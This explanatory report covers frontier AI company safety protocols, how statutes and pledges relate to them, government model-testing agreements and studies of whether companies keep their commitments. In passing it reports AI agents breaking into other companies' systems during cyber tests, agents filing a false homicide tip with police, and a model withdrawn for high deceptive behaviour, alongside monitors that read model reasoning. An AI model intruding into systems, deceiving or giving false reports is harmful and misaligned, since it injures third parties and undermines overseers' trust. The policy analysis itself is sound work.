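# Voluntary AI safety protocols and their relationship to regulation

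## What company safety protocols are and how law can relate to them

An AI safety protocol is a document in which a company sets out how it will test its AI models for severe risks, what safeguards it will add if a test reveals a dangerous ability, and who decides whether to release the model. Most of the companies that write them are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic calls its protocol a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The protocols deal mainly with harm on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

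Companies began to publish AI safety protocols in 2023, before any statute required them. Lawmakers have since built on them, so a protocol that a company wrote for its own use may now also matter to a regulator, an auditor or a judge. How much it matters depends on how the law treats it.

### The 2023 proposal

The idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's September 2023 proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, asked each developer to state in advance what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop deploying or enlarging its models until those protections improved. METR wanted a policy to have five components: limits (the test results that would make it unsafe to continue), protections, evaluation procedures that catch early warning signs,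 a response that includes readiness to pause, and accountability, so that outsiders could verify that the developer was keeping its promises.

METR illustrated the scheme with biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would have to ensure that no user could get that help and that no thief could copy the model and remove its restrictions. If the developer could not block the help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the model as well as it could and build no more like it until its security was adequate.

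The proposal also had political appeal, because people who feared catastrophe and people who thought that fear premature could both accept a pause that depended on test results. That compromise works only if the tests are accurate, and METR conceded that the science of such tests was very new. It also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. It revised that passage in October 2023 after readers worried that it thought otherwise. METR hoped companies would try out tests and procedures that regulators could later adapt.

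Anthropic issued the first such policy that same month. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published protocols.

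### What a protocol contains

A protocol usually opens with a list of risk categories. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research itself. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI left political persuasion out of its protocol because it did not meet these criteria, and handles it through its usage rules instead.

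Within each category, the company sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Tests then measure how close a model is to each threshold. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may seem less capable than it is, so OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse and gives them the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

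Each threshold has matching safeguards. Some limit what users can get from the model, while others protect the model from theft or guard against harmful actions it takes on its own. The document also specifies who approves a release and how the company may amend the text.

Protocols differ in how firmly they bind the company. All twelve that METR compared allow for revision, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and only eight for halting development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, because the world might be less safe if a cautious developer stopped while others continued.

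### One protocol at work: cyberattack capability

OpenAI, for example, applied the April 2025 version of its safety framework to GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. It has since begun to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

That version has two thresholds for cyberattack capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given a general instruction. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked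 out what those safeguards should be, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had.

Testing starts with automated evaluations. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, shows why a single score is seldom enough. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But some of those flaws were probably in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and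 also found and used two unreported flaws.

The deeper study tested Astra on real software, with experts who supervised for safety but could not give hints. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public release's protections, so they had Astra try the official version, which it broke into after another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account. Results from Irregular, an outside laboratory, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

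Irregular's finding does not fit neatly with a threshold that depends on hardened targets. The framework allows for this because it bases the decision on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical.

OpenAI had suspected this since 7 August. Before that date, agents running one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks to tighten security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the suspicion about Astra arose, the company began using software tools to monitor every use of the model and kept many workloads on hold until they met stricter security rules. Smaller-scale training continued. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back. On 1 September,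 it published the Critical finding in *Path to Astra* (2026), which also described what safeguards at that level had to cover.

The safeguards had to protect against malicious users and against the model acting without authorisation. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests more reliably and restricted advanced security work to a small group of testers. In tests designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To prevent unauthorised action, OpenAI added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task. Staff described these measures and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. The advisory group based its recommendation on this report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

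"Leadership" in the framework means the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership appoints the advisory group for one-year terms and may decide without it. A committee of the board of directors can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. No public authority has a vote at any step.

### Three ways to write a rule

A legislature that wanted more than a company's promise could write its requirement in several ways. One risk it could address is the theft of model weights, the files that hold a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can train it to stop refusing requests.

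The law could prescribe specific measures, such as requiring employees to have a hardware security key, a stated justification and a colleague's approval before they can access model weights. Anthropic (2026) lists similar steps among the controls it planned in October 2024, and a statute would make them binding on every developer. Inspectors can quickly check compliance with such a rule, but the rule becomes outdated, and a firm with a better method must still follow the old one.

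The law could instead set the outcome, requiring that a model's weights withstand a certain class of attacker by whatever means the firm prefers. Anthropic uses a similar standard when it suggests that developers of models able to help create novel biological weapons would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". The research organisation RAND defined that level as security that should stop most operations by the world's most capable state hacking services. Compliance with such a rule is hard to measure, because a skilled thief can leave no trace and a year without a known theft may only mean that nobody capable has tried.

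Alternatively, the law could require companies to write a plan. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety framework, which must describe, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet that law and its European counterpart. The framework lists encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by more than one person, all measures that OpenAI chose itself. An official can ask whether the plan covers the required subjects and whether the company follows it.

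Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named this third approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They classified regulation by whether government intervenes when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its output reaches the world. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage. It requires firms to plan and run their own risk controls but leaves the content of the plan largely to them. Coglianese and Lazer thought it most promising where firms differ too much for one prescribed measure to suit them and where regulators cannot easily measure the result. Weight security arguably meets both conditions, which is a reason to consider the approach but does not prove that firms will plan well. The evidence on whether firms plan well under such rules comes from older industries.

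In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a closer partnership called enforced self-regulation, in which a firm writes its own rules and a public authority approves or enforces them. In the version they proposed, the authority does both. It can send back a draft that is too lax, and once it has approved the rules, breaking them is illegal. SB 53 partly matches this version, since California can penalise a developer that departs from its framework, but no official has to approve the framework first.

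### Where protocol and law can meet

At one extreme, the protocol has no link to the law. The company writes it by choice and, if it breaks its commitments, answers to its staff, customers and the press. Anthropic describes its policy as a "voluntary framework" and uses separate documents to address statutory duties that go further than the policy or differ from it.

A legislature can also require companies to have a protocol, as California did in SB 53. OpenAI designates its Governance Framework, formally the Frontier Governance Framework, as the document that the law requires, and keeps its Preparedness Framework as a separate voluntary approach that in places goes beyond the law. The two documents only partly overlap. The Governance Framework's definition of risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the thousands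 of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore fall outside the statutory duty to comply.

Under official recognition, by contrast, a public authority accepts that a company has met a legal obligation if it follows a certain document. The company gains some certainty in return for accepting the document's terms. The European Union's Code of Practice offers developers this route. It also shapes the content of protocols, because a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached.

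The law can also require outside audits or reward companies that submit to them. An auditor instructed to check only whether a company followed its own protocol could give a clean report even if the protocol is weak. To judge whether the safeguards are good enough, the auditor needs a standard that the company did not write.

Finally, a protocol can be used as evidence in court, even where no AI statute mentions it. A consumer authority might argue that a company deceived the public by advertising safeguards it did not apply. Someone injured through the use of a model might cite the company's protocol, or a competitor's stricter one, to show what a careful developer would have done. The company might also cite its protocol in its defence.

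These links can coexist, and one company may be subject to several of them for the same model.

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Labels such as "voluntary" and "mandatory" hide a good deal of this variety. Five plainer questions bring it out:

- Who writes the protocol?
- Who may change it?
- Who checks it?
- What does a breach cost?
- What happens if the protocol is too weak?

Who writes a protocol matters because the writer sets the thresholds that determine when safeguards become necessary. The power to amend it can matter just as much. Anthropic put nine versions of its policy into effect between September 2023 and July 2026, and OpenAI's leadership approves changes to the Preparedness Framework by the same procedure it uses for releases. Frequent revision may reflect learning in a young field, but it may also let a company that is about to miss a commitment rewrite it first,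 unless someone outside the company must approve the change or at least be notified.

A company's own staff, an auditor it hires, or an official with the power to demand documents can check whether the company follows its safety protocol. OpenAI provides for outside testing, where available, when it decides that a release warrants it. In its framework, the company also promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when an employee's report of a violation proves well founded. A statute can add a fine, and a court can award damages.

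The last question is easy to overlook because a company can comply fully with a weak protocol. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI does not need anyone outside the company to agree with that judgement. Requiring a company to follow its own protocol does not fix this, because the company decides what the protocol says. Someone else must have the authority to reject the protocol or hold the company to a standard it did not set.

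## Pledges and agreements where no binding standard exists

No federal statute in the United States governs how companies build, test or deploy the most capable AI models. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a June 2026 commentary on LessWrong, quotes Representative Lori Trahan making this complaint. The country therefore has no binding federal standard, meaning a requirement that carries a legal penalty if a company breaches it, whatever the company has promised. Instead, it has had a series of promises since 2023. Some are short public texts that several companies sign together, usually at a government's request. Others are agreements in which a single company lets officials test its models.

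A promise can be useful even if there is no penalty for breaking it. Journalists, researchers and rivals can measure a company's conduct against it. It can bring together competitors who would otherwise have little reason to discuss safety. Companies can try out procedures before any legislature has to choose among them, and officials can examine models that they have no legal power to demand. The arrangements made since 2023 have done these things to very different degrees.

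### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined President Biden at the White House to announce a common set of promises. According to O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press, the main ones included testing their models for major biological and cyber risks, with independent experts doing part of the testing. The companies also promised to set up ways to report vulnerabilities, use digital watermarks to help people tell AI-generated images from real ones, and publish the flaws and risks they found, including effects on fairness and bias.

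Anyone can check whether a company has published a report on risks or opened a channel for reporting flaws. The pledge's promise of partly independent testing is much harder to check, because an afternoon of testing by one consultant might satisfy it. Researchers have since scored the signatories against the pledge, with uneven results.

Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the administration would use every lever it had, but NPR found no exact plan for holding companies to account if they fell short of their pledges (republished by Michigan Public, 2023).

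The pledge did bring competitors together in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded shortly afterwards. *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, by the law firm Akin, lists the forum's aims, which include safety research, best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, and sharing information with lawmakers and academics. Companies have good reason to cooperate on some of this even while they compete. If one developer finds a way around its model's safeguards, the same method may well work on its rivals' models, and a warning is easy to pass on.

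The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described such pledges as a bridge to government action. Biden issued an executive order the following month, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) traced that order back to the companies' pledge, which Apple had just become the sixteenth company to sign. Unlike the pledge, the order required developers to share safety test results with the federal government. That requirement ended when President Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term, according to an Associated Press report on the site of the Utah broadcaster KSL. The companies' own protocols remained in place because they did not depend on the order.

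### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge specifically about safety protocols, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, and four more joined later. The signatories included companies from the United States, Europe, the Gulf, South Korea and China.

Each company promised to publish a safety protocol before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The protocol had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could achieve that, the company would not develop or deploy the model. This was close to what METR had proposed eight months earlier, but added a deadline.

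The date made the promise much easier to check, because an outsider could see on that day whether a document existed and covered the listed subjects. As a rough measure of the result, METR counted twelve published protocols in 2025, against twenty eventual signatories. Each company sets its own thresholds, and so decides how strict its protocol is, although the commitments invite companies to consider the views of outside bodies, including their home governments "as appropriate".

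The protocols also gave legislators working examples to copy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of US state bills and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators may have preferred procedures that companies had already tried. Companies may also have fought hardest against the bills that would have changed their practice most. Either explanation would fit the pattern of which bills passed and which failed.

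### Testing agreements with the US government

Governments have arranged to test AI models through agreements with companies, since a published protocol does not let officials test the model it describes. The journalist David Sanger (2026) notes that Biden's order created a small unit in the Commerce Department, the US AI Safety Institute, to do this testing. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let the institute examine their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and continued the testing. In 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute on the same day and gave the British testers a broader remit.

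No statute required these five companies to take part, but they had reasons to accept. Government testers may know of attack methods that remain classified, and customers will probably give more weight to a finding that the developer did not write. The agreements also let officials check a company's test results against the model itself.

The public benefit of testing depends largely on what the testers do with their findings. By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its reports and had no permanent head, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. One director had lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for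 Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to a White House office, an arrangement PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also describes. Some critics feared the White House might alter or mute the unit's findings to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the unit more prominence and money. Either could happen, and without public reports, outsiders cannot tell what the testers found in a model or whether its developer acted on the findings.

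### The June 2026 executive order on early access

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model gave Washington a more urgent reason to want early access. The preview version found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The White House then asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to the model, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

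Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text in the Federal Register, several agencies build a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. These partners should include defenders of critical infrastructure, who could then find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable tool.

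Under a final clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had opposed an earlier draft, cited that clause in defending the order. He also pointed out that the order allowed 30 days of early access, down from 90 in the draft. He argued that this shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases, and that only models with a substantial advance in cyber capability would be reviewed.

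Other commentators quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* were less comfortable with the order. The policy analyst Neil Chilson observed that it sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model qualifies, so a company might wait some time before its 30 days began. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued that if the criteria are classified, most researchers at a company cannot know whether the model they are training meets them. Samuel Hammond worried less about a slide into licensing but wanted CAISI, a civilian body, to run the tests, partly because foreign customers might distrust a model that a spy agency had passed. The commentary itself added that the 30 days run before release to *other* partners, which might keep out independent testers such as METR or the British institute.

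The Trump administration finalised its AI framework in August but did not disclose the contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 9 September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

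According to leaked details in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), companies would have to keep a submitted model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees' access might be limited. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Officials may well learn a great deal from this arrangement, but outsiders cannot hold the government or the companies to terms they have not seen.

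### The White House accord of September 2026

The next agreement was public from the start and much less specific. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Trump published the one-page, 308-word accord on his social network, Truth Social (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

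The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of what they agreed to, which is a system of four layers:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or otherwise entering technical systems in unintended ways.
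- **An internal team.** The company gives a team the authority to check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive the reports of the internal team and the auditor, and see that the company deals with the problems.

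The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They write that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that they will carry out the controls and audits whether or not a government requires them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The National Law Review points out that it imposes no penalties, names no federal agency to supervise compliance and creates no system of government certification. Outlook India takes "morally binding" to mean political, investor and reputational pressure.

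Sanger found the accord strikingly similar to the 2023 pledge, in which companies also agreed to monitor themselves through layers of protection. He thought it went further in one respect, because the companies would embed outside experts in their development work with the power to blow the whistle. That reading may be generous, since the auditor in the published passages assesses whether controls work, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document specifies no common testing method. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission who now co-directs the AI Now Institute, told the Associated Press that the 2023 pledge was more specific, with guidelines for tests and transparency reports that the accord lacks.

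The parties have since added some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and that the White House announced the results. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Outsiders will at least be able to ask in January whether a company has an auditor. It is still unclear how demanding the minimum standards will be.

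### The Paris Call and China's mixed approach

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk, which makes it a weaker standard in that respect than the Seoul commitments of two years earlier. The alerts may prove more valuable, because the first developer to see a new kind of failure is often the only one that knows about it.

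OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the accord. Microsoft joined only the Paris Call, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call.

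China combines voluntary commitments with binding rules. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. Scott Singer compared these with Western pledges in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) and found similar commitments on adversarial testing and transparency. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion. Those rules were written largely to control content, so the voluntary commitments may still matter for other risks, such as chatbots helping users develop biological weapons.

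### Gaps in the pledges, and the replies to them

A pledge covers only the companies that join it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomed the September accord, pointed out that nothing in it would stop a new frontier developer from ignoring the four layers. Smaller companies also had no say in rules that may one day govern them. The June framework has the same gap in coverage if it does leave out open-weight models, because the Chinese models that most worry US officials are open-weight.

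One reply is that few companies are involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead American developers, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. All three are bound by the accord, Google DeepMind through its parent. Cato suggests another reply, that courts might come to treat the accord as industry custom and hold outsiders to it. That would happen only after someone had been harmed and sued, a lag that Cato acknowledges. The first reply is stronger for now, but it will hold only while the leading group stays small and American.

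The accord also does not specify who the auditor will be. It has no rules on an auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, and the company need not publish the audit report. The public may therefore have to take a company's word that it passed. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, told the Associated Press that both internal teams and hired evaluators can come under undue pressure.

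Cato argues that letting companies choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one avoids the usual problems of licensing and lets them adapt as the technology changes. The National Law Review argues that an auditor chosen by the company can do a meaningful review, but that its credibility depends on safeguards nobody has yet written. In October, OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. Nvidia and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, did not respond.

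The lack of any penalty drew the sharpest disagreement. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". He said that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other and that he expected serious safety problems soon. Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the 2023 pledge and has consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that its drafters knew at the time that promises alone would not be enough. Biden's executive order was supposed to supply the rest. Buchanan thought the case for federal action had grown stronger because models had become so much more capable.

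Sacks defended the accord, saying that companies were accepting responsibility and adding internal controls and external audits. He called it far better than "waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". He may be right about the international agreement, but Robinson and Buchanan were asking for a domestic law, which Congress could pass without any other country's consent. His comparison omits that option. Some critics go further and argue that pledges make such a law less likely.

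Cato answers the problem of enforcement more directly, arguing that the Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an investigation into several AI companies, could punish a signatory that breaks its public promise. Concern for reputation may also influence companies. In the days before the signing, OpenAI stopped work on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, without an order from any regulator, after the model showed high levels of deceptive behaviour. This is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a setback for the sake of safety, but it does not show what the same company would do if a rival were about to overtake it. Sanger also observes that companies discovered almost all of the summer's incidents only after they had happened.

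Cato's own reservations are that the accord does not specify what the government may do to a signatory that falls short, or which agency would decide whether its controls are "robust". A clean audit might or might not protect a company from legal action. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notification and remediation were "not optional", although it had signed a voluntary agreement with the company less than two weeks earlier.

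### How other law and state power limit the pledges

Antitrust law limits the promises companies can make together. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued that such work need not wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of cooperation. Sharing a test method is unlikely to harm customers, but an agreement to hold back products looks much more like the restriction of output that antitrust law exists to prevent. A president's signature on a voluntary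 accord may not protect companies, since the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials' tacit approval gives competitors no immunity. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would have welcomed guidance from regulators.

The government can also make a voluntary arrangement feel compulsory. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to both. The disclaimer did not prevent this because it limits only what officials may do under that part of the order, not their powers under other laws. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request,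 and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. OpenAI might have agreed to the delay anyway, but it had just seen the government restrict another company's models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and to the lack of a statute that sets limits or lets companies appeal to a court.

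The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned a different kind of self-imposed rule, the limits a company places on how customers may use its models. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin blocked the measure provisionally in March 2026 and permanently on 27 August. She refused even a seven-day delay, noting that the government had been under her earlier order for more than five months and had had ample opportunity to identify any harm, according to MINT Research (2026). The White House had by then addressed the problem another way, through a national security memorandum of 5 June. It limits suppliers' freedom to interrupt,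 degrade or change a model's service in national security work without the government's approval. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, which Fudan University summarises, connects that clause directly to the dispute. A company that wants such contracts may now have to give up some of its power to enforce its own usage rules.

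## Whether companies keep to their own protocols

The 2023 pledge and the Seoul commitments left it to companies to carry out their promises. Researchers and campaign groups have since scored the results. Some scores record whether a company has published a protocol, and others grade the protocol's quality. Very little of the evidence is about whether companies followed their protocols, though most readers probably assume a safety score measures this.

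### Whether a protocol exists

The easiest commitment to check is publication. The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their protocols, and that month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, released its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

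The companies had not all failed in the same way. An early version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes a framework from Meta and a draft from xAI, but nothing from 01.AI. Meta and xAI would both get credit in a simple count of documents. The Midas Project was harsher because it compared each company's work with every component of the pledge.

### How good the protocols are on paper

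SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, grades the written protocols. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs that process. A company scores 0% on a criterion that its protocol does not mention and 100% for exemplary practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

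According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic scored highest in an earlier round of ratings with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak".

A company could follow every commitment in a protocol that promises little and still score badly on this scale, so Anthropic's 35% does not mean that it kept about a third of its promises. The scale also compares AI companies with older industries, which have had decades to learn how their products fail, so some of the shortfall may reflect how young the field is. But a company needs no scientific advance to write down who can stop a release or which test result triggers a safeguard. It may prefer to leave these details vague because a precise promise is easier to break.

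The best-known grades of AI companies combine the quality of their documents with their conduct. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of experts graded companies in six domains on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The institute campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so it is not a neutral party. Anthropic led with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, and none of the nine companies scored above a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which has the most developed AI safety law.

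These grades combine assessments of safety frameworks, transparency, governance, documented harms and preparations for severe failures. As eWeek points out, they do not certify how safely a particular model behaves. A company could improve its grade by publishing more about what it already does.

Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual practices. They noted companies still lacked independent oversight, transparent models of how harm might occur, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. Most of these are faults in the documents, so they are good evidence that the protocols are weak but much weaker evidence that companies break them.

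### Whether companies did what they promised

The most careful study of whether companies keep their commitments concerns the White House pledge, not the companies' own protocols. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all sixteen signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

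The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

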